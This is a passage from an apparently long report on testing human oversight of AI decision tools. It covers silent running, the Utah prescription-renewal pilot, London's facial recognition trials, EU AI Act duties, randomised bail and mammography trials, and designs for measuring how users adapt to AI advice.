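The human participants had an easier task than real patients in one respect, because they started from a written description of the illness. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between a patient's own account and a ready-made case, which doctors close by taking a history. It cites a classic study of 80 outpatients in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking a history matched the final one in 66 cases. But real patients can notice new symptoms and have a stronger reason to get the answer right, so it is hard to say whether the experiment overstates or understates the problem.

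Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and the three models they tested are now well out of date. Newer models may ask better questions, which would reduce the first loss, or explain their advice more clearly, which would reduce the second. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested how well newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judge how urgently patients need care. It found that measured failures depended partly on whether the test used natural messages or a rigid exam format. But its patients' messages were also prepared in advance, so it cannot show whether people now get better results. Finding out would require repeating Bean and colleagues' experiment with current models and a new control group.

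## Silent running, limited live use and the legal conditions for both

During silent running, the AI's outputs on live cases go into a hidden log while staff work as they did before. Testers later compare each output with what the staff decided and with what happened to the person concerned. Silent running is often the first time a system is tested on real cases as they arrive, and bad advice cannot harm anyone. In limited live use, which normally comes next, a few people at a few sites see the outputs and act on them.

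### What silent running reveals

Live data can differ enough from the data used to build a model to make the model useless. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have an obstruction. In development its AUC was 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen obstructed case had a 90% chance of getting a higher score than an unobstructed one. In silent running the AUC fell to 0.50, which is no better than chance. The team found that the infants' ages and the sides of their obstructed kidneys differed from those in the development data, and that the image format had changed. After corrections, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent cases. The further sets matter because a model repaired on one set of cases will usually score well on that set.

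Missing data are another common surprise. An archive may list a blood result under the time the nurse drew the sample, although the result arrived two hours later. A model tested on the archive gets the result early, but in silent running the result is not yet available.

Silent running also shows how many alerts staff would have to handle. Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 patients a day, of whom 20 have a given condition. If the system flags 16 of the 20 and 5% of the other patients, it produces 65 alerts a day, of which about a quarter are correct. At six minutes each, checking them would take six and a half hours a day. The hospital can learn this without interrupting nurses, and it also learns the base rate of errors, which it needs to plan a scenario test.

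Comparing outputs with outcomes is difficult. If the AI predicts that a patient will deteriorate, but a nurse treats the patient on her own initiative and the patient recovers, the prediction looks like a false alarm. Testers can ask independent experts to judge the disagreements without telling them which answer came from the AI. *AI as an intervention* suggests measuring a more immediate outcome that is correlated with the one that matters.

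The log may also contain urgent findings. In an NHS evaluation described in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, neither radiologists nor clinicians could see the AI's outputs, and the evaluators reviewed them afterwards using anonymised data. This kept the AI from influencing the comparison and made approval easier, because nobody's care changed. But if the AI detects a cancer that the radiologist missed, the patient doesn't benefit until someone reads the log, and anonymised records may make that patient hard to trace. A plan for silent running should therefore specify who may disclose the AI's outputs to clinicians during the evaluation, and for which findings.

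*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, reports that silent trials vary widely in terminology and reporting and that healthcare has no formal guidance for them. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* states that such studies typically qualify for a quicker ethics review in the US, but the ethics board must still decide whether the system counts as a medical device. The guide also requires checks across patient subgroups and stress tests with difficult inputs, such as images distorted by metal implants, before the next stage.

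The NHS evaluators noted that hiding the outputs eliminated the risk of automation bias. It also meant that their evaluation could not measure that bias or produce a catch rate, because nobody accepted or rejected any outputs. *TRIAGE* similarly says that hidden use can detect changes in the cases or in the model's calibration, but that visible use is needed to measure how outputs change clinicians' decisions. A hospital can learn from silent running that it should expect 65 alerts a day, but not whether nurses will still be reading them in the third week.

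### Letting a few people act on the output

Limited live use needs a fallback that lets staff return to the old procedure the same day. It also needs a rule for when to stop or expand the trial, written before the first case, because people who have spent a year on a system will find reasons to continue. Observers on site can see what the log leaves out. A log records that a nurse accepted an output, but not that she did so before opening the patient's record.

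In 2022, Baptiste Vasey and colleagues published DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline for early clinical studies of this kind. It has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. Under the guideline, researchers should report how much people used the system, whether they used it as intended, how often they agreed with it, and when and why they departed from its recommendations. They should also report errors by the system or its users, changes made to the system during the study, usability, and how users' performance changed as they learned.

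Researchers who follow DECIDE-AI will publish most of what a reader needs to judge the oversight. But DECIDE-AI is a reporting guideline. It does not set a minimum share of AI errors that doctors must catch, or require studies to plant errors. A study could comply while reporting only that doctors agreed with the AI most of the time.

### Relaxing review in steps: prescriptions in Utah

A pilot in Utah shows how hard it is to interpret agreement between doctors and AI. Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions for 191 common drugs, and the state has agreed to relax doctors' review in stages. Healthesystems and Stanford University's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* both report that doctors check renewals for the first 250 patients before they take effect, then review those for the next 1,000 afterwards. But Fortune (2026) reports 250 renewals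 in each category of medication, followed by a check of 10% of later cases, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also gives 10% for the second stage. If ten renewals are dangerous, a review of every case will include all ten, but a 10% sample has a 35% chance of including none.

Seven months into the pilot, review had not yet been relaxed, and doctors were still authorising every renewal. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and that disagreements between the AI and doctors had involved at most "minor-to-moderate risk". The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

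In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When they disagreed, a second doctor looked at the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. According to Fierce Healthcare, the second doctor saw only cases that the first had questioned, so the second opinion could only raise the figure. The figure would have been 100% if the doctors had approved everything without reading it. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own, although the state has begun an independent review.

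Even if the first 250 renewals contained no serious error, the true rate could still be as high as 120 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. After 1,250 renewals without a serious error, that upper limit would fall to 24 in 10,000. Doctronic's founders told Fortune that tens of thousands of patients might use the system in its first year. Both limits assume that the doctors notice every serious error, which nobody has tested. Planting some unsafe renewals in their queue would be an easy way to test this before relaxing the review.

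Changing the system partway through creates another problem. Doctors thought the AI had been too cautious in 31% of the cases where it declined to renew, and one of the founders said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That may well be sensible, but the results for the cautious version would then be weak evidence about the new one, and the count should arguably start again.

### London's facial recognition trials

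The Metropolitan Police tested live facial recognition ten times between 2016 and 2019. Cameras scanned passers-by, software compared their faces with a watchlist, and officers in a control room decided whether each alert was credible. If they thought it was, officers on the street stopped the person and checked their identity. *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) is based on observations of the last six trials from inside the control rooms.

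| What happened to the alert | Number |
|---|---|
| Left out (three before street teams were in place, one repeat) | 4 |
| Officers rejected it | 16 |
| Officers accepted it, but lost the person in the crowd | 4 |
| Officers stopped the person, who was not the one on the watchlist | 14 |
| Officers stopped the person, who was the one on the watchlist | 8 |
| Total | 46 |

These totals agree with the report's alert-by-alert accounts. Fussey and Murray say only that eight of the 42 matches were *verifiably* correct, though people often quote the resulting 19% as the software's accuracy. Nobody checked the identities of the 16 people whose alerts officers rejected, so some of them may have been on the watchlist.

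For the same reason, nobody can calculate the officers' catch rate, but it was at most 53%. They accepted at least 14 wrong alerts, and if all 16 alerts they rejected were also wrong, they caught 16 of 30. If some of the rejected alerts were right, the rate was lower. Officers were supposed to accept an alert if it was more likely than not to be correct, yet only 36% of the people they stopped were the right ones. With just 22 stops, bad luck could explain part of the shortfall.

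Several details may explain why review was weak. At the first two trials, officers accepted all five alerts they could act on, all of them wrong, and they began to reject alerts only in the third. One briefing had described the technology as "100% effective" at spotting people on the list. Where street teams stood close to the cameras, a person would walk past them within seconds of an alert, which left the control room very little time. In the last trial, the practice was to intervene when opinion in the van was split.

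Street officers also received the alerts directly on handheld devices, and in the last trial they often acted before the control room had decided. That day, five plain-clothes officers stopped a 14-year-old schoolboy and led him by the wrists into a side street. The control room correctly judged the match not credible, but too late to prevent the stop.

Control room staff were sometimes wrong to reject an alert. In the same trial, they rejected one for a person whom street officers stopped anyway and who turned out to be wanted. At one of the Soho trials, officers in the van were concluding from an age difference that an alert was wrong, but a colleague had already run out and stopped the person, who was the day's only confirmed match.

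Raising the software's alert threshold might have helped more than the officers did. The system sent an alert when its similarity score reached 0.55. Fussey and Murray list the scores for the Soho and Romford trials, where officers stopped nine wrong people and eight right ones. All nine wrong matches scored 0.60 or less, and six of the eight right ones scored 0.61 or more. A threshold of 0.61 would have prevented all nine mistaken stops, but also two of the correct ones. That threshold is chosen in hindsight from 17 stops, so the exact number means little. But the police could have used silent running to look for a better threshold before stopping anyone.

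There were other ways to design the trials. Fussey and Murray mention a Berlin trial that used volunteers as its watchlist, and American trials that measured technical performance in live conditions without a police response. The London police put their own officers and staff on a separate "blue" list to monitor how well the system recognised known faces. They could have tested the control room in a similar way by inserting alerts they knew to be wrong.

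### What has changed in London since

Wrong alerts have become much rarer. In *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), the Metropolitan Police reported that the system produced ten false alerts between September 2024 and September 2025, or 0.0003% of more than three million faces scanned. The share of alerts that are false is more useful to someone reviewing them. Jacques (2025), in *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*, puts the total at 2,077 alerts, so about 0.5% were false, compared with at least a third in the six observed trials.

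There is no sign that officers' checks have improved as much. Officers stopped six of the ten people. The force does not explain why they didn't stop the other four. They may have recognised those alerts as errors, or they may have missed the people. In a later pilot with fixed cameras in Croydon, the Metropolitan Police counted one false alert among more than 470,000 passers-by, and officers stopped that person too. At most, they caught four errors out of eleven. Eleven cases are too few to show that officers have got worse, but the improvement for the public seems to come mainly from fewer false alerts. An officer who sees one false alert in every 200 alerts also gets little practice at spotting them.

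The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of the ten people were black. The force says the sample is very small and the imbalance is not statistically significant. It had the National Physical Laboratory test the algorithm, but not the officers, for differences by race, age and sex.

In 2019, Fussey and Murray thought it "highly possible" that a court would find the trials unlawful. The force has since adopted a new policy, which the High Court upheld as lawful in April 2026 in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police*. Officers had stopped one of the claimants, Shaun Thompson, in February 2024 after the system matched him to a picture of his brother. The case was about whether the policy left officers too much discretion over where and against whom to use the cameras. The judges refused to admit expert reports on the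 technology's reach and effectiveness because they were not relevant to that question. The ruling therefore provides no evidence that officers catch wrong alerts.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act is the most detailed attempt so far to make human oversight a legal duty, though it does not apply in London. It distinguishes between providers, who develop a system, and deployers, who use it.

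| Articles | Main duty | Closest they come to testing oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively | Overseers must be able to detect anomalies, interpret outputs correctly, and override or stop the system |
| 26 | Deployers must give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Deployers must monitor the system and suspend its use if it may present a risk |
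| 60–61 | Tests in real-world conditions need an approved plan and, usually, participants' informed consent | Qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the outputs |
| 72 | Providers must collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life | The data must let providers evaluate whether the system still complies, including with Article 14 |

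Articles 60 and 61 of the EU AI Act amount to rules for limited live use. A test may last six months, with one extension of up to six more, and participants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. The provider must suspend or end the test after a serious incident unless it can fix the problem immediately. Article 60 was written for uses such as hiring, credit and policing, while medical devices have their own rules on clinical investigations. Silent running on live cases probably also falls under Article 60, since the Act's definition of real-world testing covers temporary testing outside a laboratory or simulation. Silent running easily meets the requirement that outputs can be disregarded, but getting consent is harder. People who refuse may differ from those who agree, so the test could miss some of the population it was meant to study.

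Police can test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible and the test has no negative effect on the people concerned. Silent running might meet the second condition, but a trial like London's, with its 14 mistaken stops, would be hard to reconcile with it. The Act also places separate restrictions on live facial recognition.

Article 14 also requires two competent people to confirm a remote biometric identification separately before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law can waive this for the police. Under such a rule, police in London would have had to stop intervening when opinion was split. They would probably also have missed the one wanted person found that day in Soho.

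None of these articles requires anyone to show what share of errors overseers catch. The best argument that the Act requires this indirectly rests on Article 9, which requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds set in advance and to make sure that the systems meet the Act's other requirements. One of these is Article 14, which requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system, and it is hard to see how a provider could know this without watching some people try. But a provider could argue that its metrics cover the system's accuracy and that its screen has a stop button. Most providers of systems for uses such as hiring and credit assess their own compliance, so a system can go on sale without any outsider challenging that argument.

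McClune (2026) complains in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* that nobody says exactly how to meet or enforce the oversight duty. The EDPS says more generally that rules based on simple assumptions about oversight can leave providers and deployers with unclear duties. It suggests that deployers should treat a system as if it were making the decisions by itself when operators rely heavily on its recommendations.

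Regulators have some time to clarify this because an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, as The National Law Review reported that month. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that are already covered by their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

### Usability tests for medical devices in the US

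American practice for medical devices comes closer to testing the person and the machine together. In guidance from 2016, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks manufacturers to identify critical tasks, meaning those that could cause serious harm if a user did them wrongly or not at all. If there are any, representative users should perform them with the final design, under realistic conditions and with realistic training. The FDA recommends at least 15 people from each distinct user group. The manufacturer then has to investigate every serious mistake and difficulty, including its cause.

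Noticing a wrong AI output looks like a critical task if missing it could seriously harm a patient. But the guidance predates most medical AI, and it includes no instruction for manufacturers to plant wrong outputs and no numerical pass mark. Like the small groups in prototype tests, 15 people can reveal common design faults but can't establish a high catch rate. If each person were shown one planted error and all 15 caught it, the true catch rate could still be as low as 82%, at 95% confidence.

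Some software is exempt from these tests. Under a 2016 law, certain decision-support software for health professionals does not count as a medical device if the professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations and need not rely mainly on them. Manufacturers don't have to show that professionals actually do this review.

### Should the law require a test of oversight?

While the AI Act was still a proposal, an article in The Parliament Magazine argued that the Act should require randomised trials, as part of the approval process for high-risk systems, to find out whether and how human oversight can work. If people could not prevent a system's biases, the article said, nobody should use it in that form. It cited an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. It also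 noted that the Uber car in Tempe alerted its driver 0.2 seconds before the collision, so a test of that warning would have failed with even the most attentive driver.

Legislators did not adopt the idea, and there are reasonable arguments against it. The provider would run the trial, but the deployer decides how many cases each overseer gets and whether managers tolerate overrides, so a good result might not hold at another workplace. Severe errors may be too rare to test in adequate numbers. A trial could also delay a system that is better than the procedure it replaces, and the cost would be hardest on small companies. A legal pass mark would cause problems too, because the best catch rate varies from one use to another and companies would have an incentive to plant obvious errors to pass.

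These objections are stronger against requiring a randomised trial for every product than against testing in general. A lighter rule could require providers to publish the catch rate and false override rate from a scenario test, along with the configuration tested and examples of the planted errors. Deployers would then repeat a small version of the test with their own staff during limited live use. The earlier calculation called for 17 overseers with ten planted errors each, which a large hospital could manage. A firm with two recruiters could not, and would have to pool its results with those of the provider's other customers, whose recruiters may work under different conditions.

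## Randomised trials in live work

Limited live use shows what people do with an AI system's advice, but not what they would have done without it. If sepsis deaths fall in the year a hospital switches on an alert, the cause may be the alert, a mild winter or better staffing. A randomised trial randomly selects where the AI's help is available, so the groups with and without it differ in other ways only by chance. These chance differences tend to shrink as the trial gets larger.

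Few trials of algorithm-assisted decisions take place in real work. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 trials, published between January 2023 and June 2026, in which people made repeated decisions with an algorithm's help. Only 68 took place in real settings, and the other 206 used laboratories or written cases.

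### Cases, operators or sites

Testers can randomise cases, the operators who handle them, or whole sites. If they randomise cases, a judge might see the AI's advice about one defendant but not about the next. The testers then compare each judge's assisted decisions with the same judge's unassisted ones, so it doesn't matter that some judges are stricter than others. Randomising cases is also easy to arrange. For example, a hospital can show the AI's output for patients with even record numbers and hide it for the rest. However, judges may apply what they learn from assisted cases to unassisted ones.

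If testers randomise operators, some people always have the AI's help and others never do, so nobody's experience with the AI affects the comparison group. But people differ in skill, and the trial needs many of them to average this out. If 20 doctors handle 100 cases each and ρ, the correlation between results from the same doctor, is 0.05, the 2,000 cases are equivalent to only about 336 independent ones, by the formula given earlier for planted errors. If 100 doctors handle 20 cases each, the equivalent number rises to about 1,026.

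Randomising sites rather than individual operators makes sense when operators affect one another. If doctors with an alert send more patients to intensive care, fewer beds remain for the patients of doctors without it. A trial that randomised doctors would then overstate the alert's benefit, because the comparison group's patients would do worse than they would have in a hospital with no alert. Colleagues also tell each other whether a system is any good. Randomising whole hospitals avoids both problems, but few organisations have enough of them.

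| What testers randomise | Main gain | Main loss | Trials, of 274 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | Compares operators with themselves, so a few operators are enough | Experience with the AI carries over into cases without it | 52 |
| Operators | Can keep people with and without AI experience apart | Differences between people add noise | 189 |
| Sites | Allows for colleagues who influence each other or share resources | Needs many sites | 11 |

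In 21 of the remaining 22 trials, everyone did the tasks first without AI and then with it. In the other trial, what was randomised was not specified. In 65 of the 189 trials that randomised operators, people switched between working with and without AI, so experience could carry over in those trials too.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

To count errors, testers need to know the right answer, and in some jobs the decision can prevent them from learning it. When a judge releases someone before trial, the court finds out whether that person commits another crime, but if the judge detains them, nobody learns what they would have done if released.

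Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering it as a graduate student while advising a company that made small loans. When a loan officer had approved an applicant whom the software would have refused, the repayment records showed whether the officer was right. When the officer had refused someone whom the software would have approved, there was no loan and so no record. Counting only the visible errors does not solve the problem. For example, a judge who detained everyone would have no visible errors, because nobody would be released to offend, but would wrongly detain many people.

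*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) showed that a randomised trial can measure how much the AI's advice changes the error rate, even though it can't measure the error rate itself. For example, a trial could show a judge the advice in 1,000 randomly chosen cases and hide it in another 1,000.

| | Judge alone | Judge with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Released, then offended | 140 | 125 |
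| Released, did not offend | 560 | 555 |
| Detained | 300 | 320 |

The calculation has four steps:

1. Count the people whom the judge wrongly released. There are 140 without the advice and 125 with it, so the advice prevents 15 of these errors.
2. Let H be the number of people in each group who would not offend if released. Nobody knows H, but because chance decided who went into which group, it is about the same in both.
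3. The judge either releases or detains each of these H people. The number wrongly detained is therefore H − 560 without the advice and H − 555 with it.
4. Subtract one from the other. H cancels out, so the judge wrongly detains 5 more people with the advice than without it.

Overall, the judge makes 10 fewer errors per 1,000 cases with the advice, which lowers the error rate by one percentage point whatever the value of H. H could be anything from 560 to 860, so the judge's error rate without advice could be between 14% and 44%.

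The two kinds of error may not be equally bad. If k is the cost of wrongly detaining someone, relative to the cost of wrongly releasing someone, then

change in the cost of errors = change in share released who offend − k × change in share released who do not offend

where both shares are out of all cases. In the example, this is −1.5 + 0.5k percentage points. The advice helps if k is below 3 and does harm if k is above 3. D'Amour points out that an organisation can calculate this from two figures it may already track, the share of people it accepts and the share of all cases that end badly. He adds that the costs often fall on different people. A lender loses money on a bad loan, while the applicant bears the cost of a wrong refusal.

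Besides randomisation, the method relies on the assumption that the advice affects what people do after release only through the judge's decision. This would fail if the judge told defendants their risk scores and some changed their behaviour as a result. Seeing the advice in one case must also not change the judge's decisions in later cases, which is harder to guarantee. Under this method, a decision to detain someone counts as correct if they would have offended if released. With cash bail, some people pay, go free and offend anyway, so a decision that counts as correct may not prevent an offence.

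### The bail trial in Dane County

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to their own trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing, the judge either demands cash bail or accepts a signature bond, which lets the person go without depositing money. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) scores the risk that someone will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. It uses nine factors covering criminal history and age, but not race or gender. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation for cash bail or a signature bond.

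The trial randomised cases, and the published analysis covers 1,891 first arrests. The researchers also worked out the recommendation for the cases where the judge did not see it, much as in silent running.

| | Judge alone (943 cases) | Judge with PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and PSA both chose a signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Judge and PSA both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| PSA chose cash bail, judge chose a signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
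| PSA chose a signature bond, judge chose cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Total agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The judge agreed with the PSA's recommendation 75.5% of the time when shown it and 69.9% of the time when it was hidden, a difference of about 5.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 2 to 10 points). Without the hidden recommendations for comparison, the 75.5% would have been easy to misread as a sign that the judge usually followed the PSA. The share of people who had to post cash hardly changed, at 25.2% without the PSA and 25.6% with it, so the advice mainly affected who had to post it.

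The judge's accuracy did not improve. For all three outcomes, the difference in the error rate was close to zero and not statistically significant, and Ben-Michael and colleagues describe the estimates as relatively precise. They also looked separately at cases where the PSA recommended cash bail and cases where it did not, and found no sign that the judge had become better at choosing which recommendations to reject.

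The PSA's weakness probably explains much of this. The trial had no group in which the PSA decided alone, so the researchers could only calculate a range for how it would have done. Of the people whom the PSA would have released but the judge did not, one end of the range assumes that all would have offended and the other that none would have. Even so, the PSA would clearly have demanded cash from more people who would not have offended than the judge did, with or without its advice. Because the PSA was less accurate than the judge, agreeing with it more often would not obviously make the judge more accurate.

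The result is better for oversight than it first looks, because the judge prevented many of the errors that the PSA would have made alone, even though the PSA did not help the judge. A trial that compared only the judge with and without the PSA would not have shown this.

These are interim data from one county, and the researchers present them as an illustration of the method rather than as final results. But they fit the wider evidence. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) concludes from a review of research on courts that risk scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that judges often override them. It also cites a review of six pretrial tools with AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73, which is better than chance but far from perfect, so a judge could have useful information that the tool lacks. For example, a judge may notice remorse or a gang tattoo,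 but may also be swayed by tiredness or a defendant's manner.

### When people change as they use the system

The Dane County analysis assumes that seeing the PSA in one case does not affect the decision in the next. It covers only first arrests, partly to make this assumption more plausible, and an earlier test on the trial's data found no sign of such an effect. Wang and Baiocchi note that the test may have been too weak to detect one. The assumption is much less safe for a doctor who uses the same system every day for months.

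Wang and Baiocchi define four effects that separate what the AI's help does at first from what repeated use does. Suppose that, six months into a trial, doctors who have never had the AI's help make 80% of decisions correctly. The figure is 88% for doctors who get the help for the first time that day, 84% for those who have had it throughout, and 76% for those who have had it throughout but lose it that day.

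| Effect | Comparison | Result in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First use against no use | 88 − 80 = +8 |
| Habituation | Long use against first use | 84 − 88 = −4 |
| Global | Long use against no use | 84 − 80 = +4 |
| Skilling | Help withdrawn after long use against no use | 76 − 80 = −4 |

The global effect is always the sum of the immediate effect and the habituation effect, here 8 − 4 = 4. A trial that reported only the +4 would suggest that the system is mildly useful. Reporting all three figures shows that the system adds 8 points for a fresh user and that half of this gain disappears with use, which is a problem the hospital can work on.

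The figures do not show why the benefit shrank. Doctors might have started to accept everything, or tired of false alarms and stopped paying attention. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out. Testers could also check whether experienced users have a lower catch rate or a higher false override rate than new ones. In either case, refresher training might help, as might showing the AI's advice only where people tend to benefit from it.

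The opposite pattern, a negative immediate effect and a positive habituation effect, would mean that people do worse at first and then learn to use the system. The remedy would be to let them practise on realistic cases before they use it on real ones.

A negative skilling effect means that people have become worse at working without the AI system. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests this may have happened to some endoscopists. In the example, doctors made 80% of decisions correctly before the system arrived, but would make only 76% correctly on a day when it was down. A hospital that counts on the old procedure as its fallback should know about this drop.

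All four comparisons use the same date because other things change during a trial. Suppose the global effect was +10 points in the first month, when all use was new, and had fallen to +4 by the sixth, when first-time users gained 8 points. Then 2 of the 6 lost points come from something other than habituation, such as easier cases or doctors' greater general experience. The other 4 come from repeated use.

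### Why randomising case by case can mislead

Most hospitals want to know what would happen if everyone used the system all the time. Randomising cases gives the wrong answer to that question if people adapt to the system, because each doctor typically has its help in half of the cases, so no doctor works always with it or always without it.

If half the exposure in the example produces half the habituation and half the loss of skill, doctors would be right in 86% of assisted cases (88 − 2) and 78% of unassisted ones (80 − 2). The trial would show a benefit of 8 points, twice the 4 points the hospital would gain from full use. Adding cases would not reduce this error, because it comes from the trial's design, not from chance.

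The error can also go the other way. Wang and Baiocchi calculated it for three simple models of how people adapt, all without any loss of skill. In their model of automation bias, people become more likely to agree with the AI the more they use it, whether it is right or wrong. In a long trial, the error approaches

−(1 − p) × (2a − 1) × b

where p is the share of cases with help, a is the AI's accuracy, and b is how much full exposure raises the chance of agreeing with the AI. If p is 0.5, a is 0.9 and b is 0.1, the trial understates the benefit by 4 percentage points. It may seem odd that automation bias would make the true benefit larger than the measured one. But in this model, agreeing more often with an AI that is right 90% of the time makes people right more often. The model leaves out the possibility that people stop catching precisely the errors they used to catch, which is the main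 worry about automation bias in oversight.

In the second model, people agree with the AI less after it gives bad advice, as with alert fatigue. The trial overstates the benefit of an AI that is usually right, because people would tire of it more if they used it fully. In the third, people gradually learn when to trust the AI, and the trial understates the benefit because they have less chance to learn with half the exposure. Testers cannot correct for the error unless they already know how people adapt.

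### Staggered starts and stops

Wang and Baiocchi propose a design that can measure all four effects. It randomises operators to have help throughout, never have it, start at different times or stop at different times. They call it a stepped double wedge, because the starts and stops form two staircases on a chart. With five months and 20 doctors, there are ten possible schedules, so a simple version assigns two doctors to each. In the third month, the doctors fall into these groups:

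| Position in month 3 | Schedules | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Help in every month so far | Always, stop in month 4, stop in month 5 | 6 |
| No help so far | Never, start in month 4, start in month 5 | 6 |
| First month of help | Start in month 3 | 2 |
| First month without help | Stop in month 3 | 2 |
| Not used for this month's comparisons | Start in month 2, stop in month 2 | 4 |

Comparing the first two groups gives the global effect. Comparing the two doctors who have just started using the AI with the six who have never had its help gives the immediate effect, and comparing those two with the six who have had help throughout gives the habituation effect. Comparing the two who have just lost the AI's help with the six who never had it gives the skilling effect. Because the schedules were assigned at random, any other differences between the groups are due to chance.

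The design leaves few people in each group. In the simple version, 16 of the 20 doctors contribute to the estimate of the global effect in month 2, but only 12 do in month 3, and only 4 in month 5. Wang and Baiocchi derive a better allocation, which minimises the worst-case error across the four effects. It puts more people in the "always" and "never" groups than on any staggered schedule. But a plain trial, in which each operator either always or never has help, is more efficient for measuring the global effect alone, and it also avoids the bias of randomising cases.

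They used simulations to compare the total error, from both bias and chance, of a staggered trial and a trial that randomised cases. Under the automation bias model, the staggered trial estimated the global effect better only with more than about 175 operators when people adapted strongly, 833 when they adapted moderately and 3,678 when they adapted weakly. Under the alert fatigue model, it needed more than 5,800 operators even when people adapted strongly. The median trial in their review had 89 operators. At that size, a staggered trial would usually estimate the global effect worse than randomising cases would, but randomising cases could not separate the other three effects without strong assumptions about how people adapt.

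A hospital that wants the four effects at only one date can use a simpler version. It gives half its doctors help from the start, then switches half of each group to the other condition for a final period. That makes four groups, one for each percentage in the example. With 88 doctors, 28 final cases each and a ρ of 0.05, the habituation effect of −4 would have a margin of error of about 6 points either way. Reducing the margin to 4 points would take nearly 200 doctors. These figures are slightly optimistic, because by the twenty-eighth case a doctor is no longer a first-time user.

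The design also assumes that colleagues do not influence each other and that the AI stays the same throughout. Staggering whole sites would deal with influence between colleagues but would need many sites. Changes in the AI are harder to avoid with language models, which vendors update often and which may adjust to the user, so the person and the system both change.

Only 51 of the 274 trials in the review (18.6%) examined adaptation, meaning whether the effect of help changed with repeated use or lasted after the help ended. The count is approximate because an AI tool did the screening and the first round of data extraction, and one researcher then corrected its answer to this question for 36 trials. The typical trial was also too short to show much adaptation. The median was 28 decisions per person, which a doctor could make in a day or two.

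### MASAI: two ways of reading 106,000 mammograms

Sweden's MASAI trial, the largest yet of AI in cancer screening, compared AI-supported reading of mammograms with standard reading in the national screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned about 106,000 women at four sites to one of the two methods. In standard reading, two radiologists read every mammogram, and the second could see the first one's assessment. In AI-supported reading, a system called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, and the score determined who read it. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes the procedure.

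| AI score | Approximate share of mammograms | Radiologists | What they saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 70% | One | The score |
| 8–9 | 20% | One | The score, then marks on suspicious areas |
| 10 | 10% | Two | The score, then marks on suspicious areas |

When an image had marks, radiologists first read it without them. They had already seen the score, though, so they knew part of the AI's answer before making their own judgment. They were told to call back any woman in the riskiest 1% unless the alarm was obviously false. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone.

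The main results come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 |
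| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With AI support, radiologists did 44% fewer readings, a reduction of 48,000, while the share of cancers detected at screening rose by almost 7 percentage points. Working time may have fallen by less than 44%, since a radiologist may spend longer on a mammogram with marks to check, but this extra time is unlikely to cancel out the reduction in readings.

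The trial's main outcome was cancers diagnosed between screenings, which are often more dangerous. The rate was 12% lower with AI support, but the difference was not statistically significant (the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher). The researchers had decided in advance that AI support would be acceptable if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly met that standard. ecancer's headline, *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), is stronger than the data support. The AI-supported group had fewer aggressive cancers between screenings (43 against 59), but Gommers and colleagues present that comparison as descriptive.

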